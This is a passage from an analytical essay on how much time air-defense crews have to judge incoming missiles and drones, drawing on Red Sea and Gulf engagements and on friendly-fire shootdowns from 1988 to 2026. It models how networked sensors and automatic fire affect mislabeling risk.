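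### How fast people can judge a track

The 20 seconds in the example are an assumption. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, timed volunteers on a similar task. The volunteers watched a simulated radar screen, clicked on objects to see details such as speed, altitude and IFF response, and followed a written decision tree to label each one hostile or non-hostile. They took 9 to 15 seconds per object. At 12 seconds each, one operator could judge 30 missiles in 360 seconds, which would just fit within the 410.

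Accuracy fell when people had more to do than they could finish. In the main part of the first experiment, each volunteer completed 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. Kaza and colleagues found that the results were close to those of a simple model in which people judge about ten objects properly and the computer labels the rest at random. Under this model, with 15 objects, the share of hostile objects labeled correctly falls from 87 percent to about 75 percent, and the share of harmless objects labeled hostile rises from about 5 percent to 20 percent.

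The volunteers were members of the public with a median age of 26, so trained crews should do better. But the researchers discarded the results of ten of the 28 volunteers because those ten had completed less than 55 percent of their tasks. The volunteers could also rest between rounds and were not under fire.

A second experiment tested whether software could make better use of people's limited time. In each round of 30 objects, the software judged most by a cruder rule and passed the rest to the volunteer. The team made less serious errors when the software passed on the cases where a human check was likely to help most than when it passed on seven at random. The gain was clear for the 14 volunteers as a group. The method makes better use of an operator during a saturation attack, but nobody checked the objects that the software judged, so a weapon built this way would fire at some tracks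 that no person had examined.

Adding tools to an operator's display can also make performance worse. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, researchers gave some participants in a simulated ship-defense task an extra tool for noticing changes on the display. These participants had one more thing to watch and reported a higher workload. They classified aircraft no more accurately than the others, and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) likewise treats interpreting combined tracks, managing alerts and verifying targets as separate demands on an operator, who has to meet them all in the same few seconds.

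### Timelines from the Red Sea

In late 2023, the Houthis, a Yemeni militia backed by Iran, began attacking ships in the Red Sea, partly with ballistic missiles. Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS *Mason* said that his crew could see such a missile one to two minutes before it arrived, which gave him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. His account appears in *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Rev's transcript of a CBS television report.

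Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS *Carney* described a similar pace to reporters (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). His crew had 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish" to determine whether the missile was inbound, whether it was inside the engagement envelope and whether any sailors were on deck. Crews often had only seconds to choose a weapon as well, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*.

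These accounts confirm that the time is very short, but both captains describe people making decisions within it. Neither captain says whether Aegis was set to fire automatically in any of the engagements.

The attacks were also spread out. The *Carney* faced 19 threats on October 19, 2023, its busiest reported day. On December 26, the destroyer USS *Laboon* and fighters from an aircraft carrier shot down 17 drones and missiles in ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. The analyst van Tol told Military Times (2024) that it "remains to be seen" how well crews and systems would handle salvos.

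Earlier detection could have given the captains more time. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper put the ballistic missiles' speed at about 3,000 miles per hour, and some of them could reach targets 300 miles away. At that speed, the longest flights would last about six minutes, and the *Mason* detected missiles only in the last one or two. A sensor that tracked a missile from launch could have added four or five minutes on the longest flights. Its track would have to show which ship was in danger to be useful for more than a warning.

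The Navy also learned to recognize signs of an attack. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez said that a Houthi reconnaissance drone often appeared five or ten minutes before a missile launch. This warning gives a captain time to clear the deck, check the local air traffic and decide which automatic rules to activate, although a missile can't be identified until it is fired.

Crews still sometimes ran out of time. In January 2024, a cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Earlier intercepts were at eight miles or more, according to *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a CNN report carried by Style Magazine. At 280 meters per second, a missile covers eight miles in 46 seconds and the last mile in less than six. Even when defenders detect a missile early, the ship needs a weapon that can fire without waiting for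 approval if the missile gets past the outer defenses.

### One hundred missiles in five minutes

In the 2026 war with Iran, air defenses faced salvos of a kind they had not faced in the Red Sea. The National's *‘Red Status. Possible incoming’* (2026) reports that Colonel Sabah Al Sabah, Kuwait's deputy air defense chief, told a London conference that Iran's first wave against Kuwait had almost 100 ballistic missiles. He said Kuwaiti forces intercepted all of them in five minutes, with "release authorities granted in seconds."

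That is about one missile every three seconds. One officer could not have examined each of them, but if ten officers had shared the work evenly, each would have had about 30 seconds per missile. The colonel was praising his own force, and he didn't say how many people shared the decisions or whether any Patriot batteries were in automatic mode. His account suggests that many people with delegated authority can keep up with a large salvo, but it doesn't prove that people chose every target.

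The next wave was 283 attack drones, which were smaller and flew lower and slower. At 20 seconds each, one operator would need more than an hour and a half to examine them all. The colonel said that over 40 days of attacks, some of the nightly waves "found the gaps."

Daily totals understate this pressure because attackers send their weapons in waves to leave defenders less time for each decision. The United Arab Emirates counted 871 missiles and drones in the first three days of the war, according to Hindustan Times' *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran’s Counterattack*. A single watch officer could manage that many if they arrived evenly, about one every five minutes.

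### Where a network adds little time

A radar plane can't warn of a missile before its launch. The Bab-el-Mandeb strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, is 20 miles wide, so a ship in the middle is 10 miles from either shore. With the same assumptions as before, the crew has 25 seconds to decide on a subsonic missile launched from the beach and no time for the faster one. The whole flight takes place inside the ship's own radar horizon, so wider detection gives the crew no more time.

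A radar's height also matters less when the target flies high. A hypersonic weapon, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver, might approach at an altitude of 30 kilometers and a speed of 2 kilometers per second. If both radars were powerful enough, the ship could detect it about 730 kilometers away and the plane about 1,070. The plane would then add less than three minutes to a warning of about six. The weapon can also turn during those minutes, so an officer who decides early may misjudge where it is headed. Against ballistic missiles, which fly higher still, networks gain time mainly from satellites and from radars near the launch sites.

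Slow drones can also leave little time. In late 2023 and early 2024, soldiers at US bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone manually. Most of the radars had a range of only about four miles, which a Shahed-136, one of the larger types, covers in about two minutes. One brigade still shot down about 80 percent of the drones aimed at its bases, though they usually came in ones and twos. Adding better radars to the network would help these crews more than automatic fire would, at least until the drones came in hundreds.

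The extra minutes can also disappear during a battle. Iran's attacks in early 2026 hit radars, communications equipment and mission-critical aircraft at US bases, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). If the ship in the example loses its link to the radar plane, its time to decide how to respond to a supersonic missile falls from 410 seconds to 12. A crew that has practiced only the slower procedure would have to learn the faster one under attack. Commanders who rely on human approval when the network is working therefore need a plan, and possibly an automatic mode, for when it fails.

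### Tying automatic fire to the time left

When a radar plane detects a few low-flying cruise missiles far out, networking weakens the argument that defenses must fire automatically because people decide too slowly. The argument still largely holds for missiles launched nearby, dense salvos of ballistic missiles, and any unit that has lost its link. Large raids by cruise missiles or drones fall in between, and whether people have time to decide depends on how many operators share the work and how safely they can group the targets.

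Because the same network can face all of these threats in one night, a fixed choice between automatic and human fire suits it poorly. A commander could instead tie automatic fire to the time left. The combat system would calculate T for each track, wait for a person's decision while any time remained, and fire by itself only when the last chance for a useful shot was about to pass. An officer facing a single subsonic missile would have up to 21 minutes to decide, and the system would rarely fire by itself, though it might do so often during a salvo like the one against Kuwait.

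Like any veto, this rule would protect a mislabeled friendly jet only if someone reached its track in time and recognized the mistake.

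## Does a shared track identify its target correctly?

Crews have shot down friendly jets and airliners after misidentifying a track. Official investigations found that some crews fired because they had lost contact with units that had better information, which is a reason to build networks, but that others fired even though their connection was working.

### Measured positions and inferred identities

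A second radar may reduce the error in an object's position from 200 meters to 10, but a crew or computer still has to infer what the object is. If a jet and a cruise missile both fly at 480 knots and 300 feet, a more accurate position doesn't show which one the radars are tracking.

Precision does help with one part of identification, which is matching IFF replies to aircraft. A reply reaches the ship separately from the radar echo, so software has to match the two, and a precise track makes this easier when aircraft fly close together. A mismatch makes a friendly aircraft appear not to have replied, and it can make some other object look friendly.

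The meaning of silence also depends on the traffic. Suppose missiles never answer IFF and 2 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer. A missile is then 50 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft, so

odds that a silent track is a missile = 50 × (missiles ÷ friendly aircraft)

| Friendly aircraft for each missile | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 50 | 50% |
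| 10 | 83% |

A silent track is more likely to be a missile during a raid than on a quiet day. Its height, speed and heading can raise the odds further, but only where missiles and aircraft differ. A crew that wrongly believes all its own aircraft have landed will put the chance of a friendly aircraft at zero and treat any silent track as a missile.

### Crews that had lost contact

Investigators have reconstructed five shootdowns in enough detail to compare them.

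| Aircraft lost | Connection to other units | Automation | Who approved the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Working data link | People ran the engagement | The ship's captain, with his superior's consent |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | None to headquarters | Computer classified the track, crew fired | The battery's crew |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Connected to a battalion post | Automatic against ballistic missiles | Nobody gave a separate order to fire |
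| Flight PS752, January 2020 | Message to headquarters failed | Probably manual | The operator, without permission |
| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | Faulty data link and IFF | A person decided; Aegis mode unreported | The ship's captain |

An American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, killing both crew members as they returned to their base in Kuwait. According to a summary of the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not only the ones Iraq might have.

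The battery queried the jet by IFF and got no answer. The inquiry thought the Tornado's IFF equipment had most likely lost power without warning the pilots. The battery had also not loaded the codes for another IFF mode. Its crew had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming at them and fired in self-defense. They approved the launch themselves, which fits Patriot's semiautomatic setting.

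The crew was working alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without a voice or data connection to battalion headquarters, the soldiers could not see the wider air traffic. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran on January 8, 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq. Iranian units were expecting retaliation. An Iranian Tor-M1, a mobile launcher with its own radar, fired two missiles at the climbing airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

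According to the final report of Iran's Civil Aviation Organization (2021), the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north. Its directions were wrong by about 105 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the coordination center, and he fired without the permission his procedures required. Bode and Watts infer that he was probably working in manual mode.

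A radar that is misaligned by an angle θ misplaces an object at range R by 2R × sin(θ/2). At 20 kilometers, an error of 105 degrees shows an aircraft 32 kilometers from its true position. Comparing the launcher's tracks with another radar's would have revealed the error, since every airliner over Tehran would have appeared in the wrong place. This assumes that Iran's account of the misalignment is true. A Canadian government forensic team concluded in June 2021 that Iran had not given a credible explanation of how and why its forces fired.

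Both cases support connecting air defense units so they can share identification. Each crew already had a track and needed to know what it was. A voice call to someone who knew the local traffic could have saved either aircraft. Neither crew needed a fire-control-quality track from another unit, so these cases don't by themselves justify letting launchers fire farther.

### Errors on a working network

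On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing along a commercial air route and answering IFF with a civilian code, but crew members reported a fighter descending toward the ship. The analyst Wills told the American Homefront Project (2025) that they thought it was an F-14 on an attack run.

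Part of the confusion arose because the crew matched the wrong information to the track. They reported an IFF code they associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the IFF query pointed there while the airliner flew on.

The aircraft's track number also changed. *Vincennes* had numbered it 4474, and the frigate USS *Sides* had numbered it 4131. The data link correctly matched the two tracks to one aircraft and kept the number from *Sides*. Another ship then reused 4474 for an American naval aircraft far away. Later analysts have suggested that when the captain asked what 4474 was doing, someone looked up that number and read him the altitude of the naval aircraft, which was descending. This explanation is plausible but is not an official finding. The Navy's investigation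 put more weight on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack.

Captain Will Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire, received consent and turned the firing key himself, less than four minutes after he first learned of a possible threat. Aegis held the right altitude and code, but the crew still had to identify the aircraft from them. Kahn and colleagues therefore simplify a little when they describe the case as a crew overriding a system that had identified the airliner correctly. The captain of *Sides*, who was following the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat.

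On April 2, 2003, ten days after the Tornado shootdown, Patriot interceptors hit a second friendly aircraft, a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the launchers were connected to a battalion post. An officer there saw a false ballistic missile track and ordered the launchers made ready. Because they were in automatic mode, that order was enough to make them fire.

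Nobody knew they were shooting at White's jet, so nobody had misjudged it. The link between the post and the batteries spread the false track and the order but added no evidence that could have exposed the mistake.

### The Defense Science Board on Patriot

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's record in the 2003 war. In its summary, *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements against Iraqi ballistic missiles as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one.

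The board was much more critical of how the force told friends from enemies. IFF had performed very poorly, and the board could not understand why the services had not fixed a weakness that training exercises had already exposed. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes also did not reliably exchange tracks or work out which tracks belonged to the same aircraft, although people assumed they did. A battery could therefore lack information it needed even when the force around it had that information.

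The board also criticized Patriot's automation. The Army had designed the system's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks and taught crews to trust the software. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. With around 60 American and allied batteries in the region, Patriot radars had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur at least once.

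The board recommended better IFF, better connections between the services' systems, and more operator control over Patriot. It saw no conflict between improving the network and giving operators more control. An argument for networks that cites the 2003 shootdowns is therefore incomplete if it omits that the board also wanted less automation.

### USS Gettysburg and the failing link

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet from its own carrier group over the Red Sea in December 2024. The jet was preparing to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the sequence from the Navy's 152-page investigation, with times in Greenwich Mean Time:

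1. At about 5 p.m. on December 21, the carrier group launched strikes on the Houthis. *Gettysburg* directed the group's air defense, but the plan for defending the returning aircraft did not reach every unit.
2. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., Link 16 was down. Ships and jets use this radio network to exchange positions and identities.
3. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges.
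4. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown."
5. At 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., *Gettysburg* fired one SM-2 at each. The first hit its target after the two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

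The ship's radar didn't help for part of this time because the crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land. They restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead also had problems with its radar.

IFF might still have saved the jets, but it was failing too. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors' reports of stale IFF replies, replies missing from the display and "IFF not correlating with CEC." The last phrase suggests that the ship's computers were not matching some aircraft's replies to their CEC tracks. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. A Navy officer told reporters that the underlying fault affected ships across the fleet, and another told them that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

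Early in the deployment, before the shootdown, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system that lets *Gettysburg* work with other units, and the problems extended to identification and joint tracking, according to Business Insider. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, and mentions no equipment fault. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so the training problem was real, but it does not fully explain the shootdown.

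A person approved these shots, and the investigators concluded that Hodges was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. They also concluded that other people could have prevented it through "action at multiple levels," a phrase quoted by Task & Purpose. One such chance came at 11:25 p.m., when a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

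CEC's contribution is less clear. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that CEC was down that night and would have identified the jet if it had been working. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. The sailors' complaint about IFF and CEC implies that the network was running at least some of the time during the deployment, but not necessarily when the ship fired.

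If Eyer is right, *Gettysburg* had lost the shared picture that might have saved the jets, and if he is wrong, the ship had that picture but could not attach the friendly identities to it. In both versions, the crew thought Link 16 and IFF were working. That belief is dangerous because a crew that trusts the network will treat a missing friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft rather than a symptom of the fault, and will have less reason to check by radio.

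### Three American jets over Kuwait

During the war with Iran, a friendly force shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) puts the incident at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on March 1, the morning of March 2 in Kuwait. It attributes the shootdown to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and notes that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Cicurel also blames air defenses in an account of the war written later that month.

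That phrase suggests a missile battery on the ground, but a different account appeared within days. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also describes the fighter's involvement as suspected. Kuwait's military mentioned "joint technical measures" after the incident without explaining them.

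No public official finding has settled the matter. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (2026) reported in late September that experts who studied footage thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the three F-15Es, but that the misidentification remained partly unexplained. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the three losses as friendly fire but does not identify the shooter.

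The incident's relevance to networks depends on who fired. A ground battery might have fired on a wrong label it received from elsewhere. A fighter pilot might have acted on instructions from a ground controller, or on his own radar and eyesight. Neither side of the argument about automatic fire should count the incident as evidence without knowing where the wrong identification began.

### How reach multiplies a labeling error

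A wrong label harms nobody unless a weapon can act on it. Let N be the number of friendly flights, p the share that the defense mislabels as hostile and r the share that pass within reach of a launcher with permission to fire automatically. The number of flights at risk is

N × p × r

Suppose the defense mislabels five of 1,000 friendly flights. If each ship and battery defends only its own surroundings, launchers might reach 5 percent of the flights. If a network lets every launcher fire on every good track, they might reach 60 percent.

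| Arrangement | Flights mislabeled | Reach | Flights at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate local defenses | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Network, no better at labeling | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| Network that halves mislabeling | 2.5 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Network that cuts mislabeling twelvefold | 0.42 | 60% | 0.25 |

The network increases reach by a factor of 12, so sharing data makes friendly flights safer only if it cuts mislabeling more than twelvefold, to below about one flight in 2,400. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the improvement in labeling has to exceed the increase in reach.

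Sharing cannot remove every cause of mislabeling. Suppose that three of the five mislabeled flights looked hostile because the nearest battery had lost contact with headquarters, as in the Tornado case, and the other two had dead transponders and were off their planned routes. A perfect connection would correct the first three labels but might not correct the other two. If it didn't, mislabeling would fall by a factor of 2.5, and 1.2 flights would still be at risk, almost five times as many as under separate defenses. Sharing alone could reduce mislabeling twelvefold only if it removed the causes of at least 11 out of every 12 errors.

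Commanders can change the other two terms. If a person has to approve each shot and catches two-thirds of the wrong labels, the network needs only a fourfold improvement in labeling to break even. If the commander also limits automatic fire to areas that cover 15 percent of friendly flights instead of 60, the network needs no improvement. Reach in this sense depends on where automatic fire is permitted as well as on the missile's range. *Gettysburg*, a single ship, could already hit aircraft well outside any zone of self-defense.

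The model leaves out the missiles that a wider network would stop. A commander who expects a heavy raid may reasonably accept some extra danger to pilots to protect thousands of people on the ground, but this benefit does not mean that a network makes friendly aircraft safer.

### Why shared labels produce shared mistakes

Ships on CEC share their measurements and can share their identification rules, so their errors can be correlated. When ten ships show the same track as hostile, their crews have not necessarily identified it independently. If the ships share a rule that wrongly treats a jet with a dead transponder as hostile, all ten will make the same mistake.

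Labels that people enter can spread in the same way. One ship's crew marks a track as hostile, a second ship's crew accepts the label, and the first crew then takes the second ship's display as confirmation. Both crews become more confident even though no new evidence has entered the network.

The *Gettysburg* case shows the effect within one crew. If each jet had independently faced a 0.5 percent chance of looking like a missile, the chance of three particular jets all looking like missiles would have been 0.005³, or 1 in 8 million. The crew targeted three within minutes. The errors had common causes, including the faulty IFF and the belief that every friendly aircraft had landed. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk on a night when errors like these may endanger many aircraft together.

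A second check reduces the danger if it fails for different reasons. Suppose two checks each mislabel a friendly flight 0.5 percent of the time, and the defense fires only if both label it hostile. If c is the share of each check's errors that come from a common cause, the chance that both are wrong is approximately

c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

| Errors from a common cause | Chance that both checks are wrong | Improvement over one check |
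|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 40,000 | 200-fold |
| 5% | 1 in 3,700 | 18-fold |
| 10% | 1 in 1,900 | About 10-fold |
| All | 1 in 200 | None |

Even a small shared cause of error removes most of the benefit of a second check. If 10 percent of errors are common to both checks, they fall short of the twelvefold improvement that the wider network needs. Adding a third radar of the same type would hardly help, because most of the remaining errors are shared by all the radars.

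A second check is better when it uses a different kind of evidence. For example, a ship can recognize signals from an aircraft's own radar, and an air traffic controller may know that a particular flight has lost its transponder. Network designers can keep such evidence useful by showing where it conflicts instead of merging it all into a single label.

In two of the naval cases, other people had better information. The captain of *Sides* had judged the Iranian airliner harmless. According to Eyer, one operator on *Gettysburg* had earlier received a valid IFF reply from the jet, and another had recognized its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the computer did not pass the report on. He adds that someone in the carrier group called the jet friendly on the air defense radio circuit. If he is right, the force had several independent checks that night, but none could stop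 the launch.

For automatic fire, a network could enforce the check by blocking a launch whenever there is credible evidence that the target is friendly, until a person has resolved the conflict. Some real missiles would get through as a result. If two independent checks each correctly confirm 90 percent of missiles, a rule that requires both will confirm only 81 percent. An enemy could also try to fake evidence that a missile is friendly. The rule would not protect an aircraft that leaves no evidence of being friendly, such as a jet with no working radio or transponder that has strayed off its route.

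### The missing trial

No armed force is known to have tested fully automatic fire across a theater, with launchers choosing their own targets from the tracks of many units. Of the incidents, the April 2003 shootdown comes closest because a connected Patriot force fired in automatic mode, but its batteries were defending against a ballistic missile, not serving as launchers in a theater-wide network. People approved the shots in the other four cases.

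The investigations also cover only failures. When a crew holds fire because a shared track identifies an unknown object as a friendly jet, no one investigates. Networks may have prevented many shootdowns without leaving a public record. Five incidents over more than 36 years, involving two countries' forces and several weapons, cannot provide an error rate for any of those weapons, let alone for the software now in service.

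A trial could at least measure the most important error, which is labeling a friendly flight hostile. In the model, the network has to make this error on fewer than one friendly flight in 2,400. If a test produces no errors in n independent flights, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The armed forces would therefore need about 7,200 independent friendly flights with no hostile labels. They could run the test on ordinary military and civilian traffic with the launchers disconnected.

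The flights would have to include the conditions that caused past mistakes, such as dead transponders, misaligned radars and a data link that fails without warning. Thousands of routine flights on a clear day would reach the required number without testing the system under these conditions. Simulation could add more difficult cases, but only those its programmers had thought of, and few people would have thought to simulate a reused track number before 1988.
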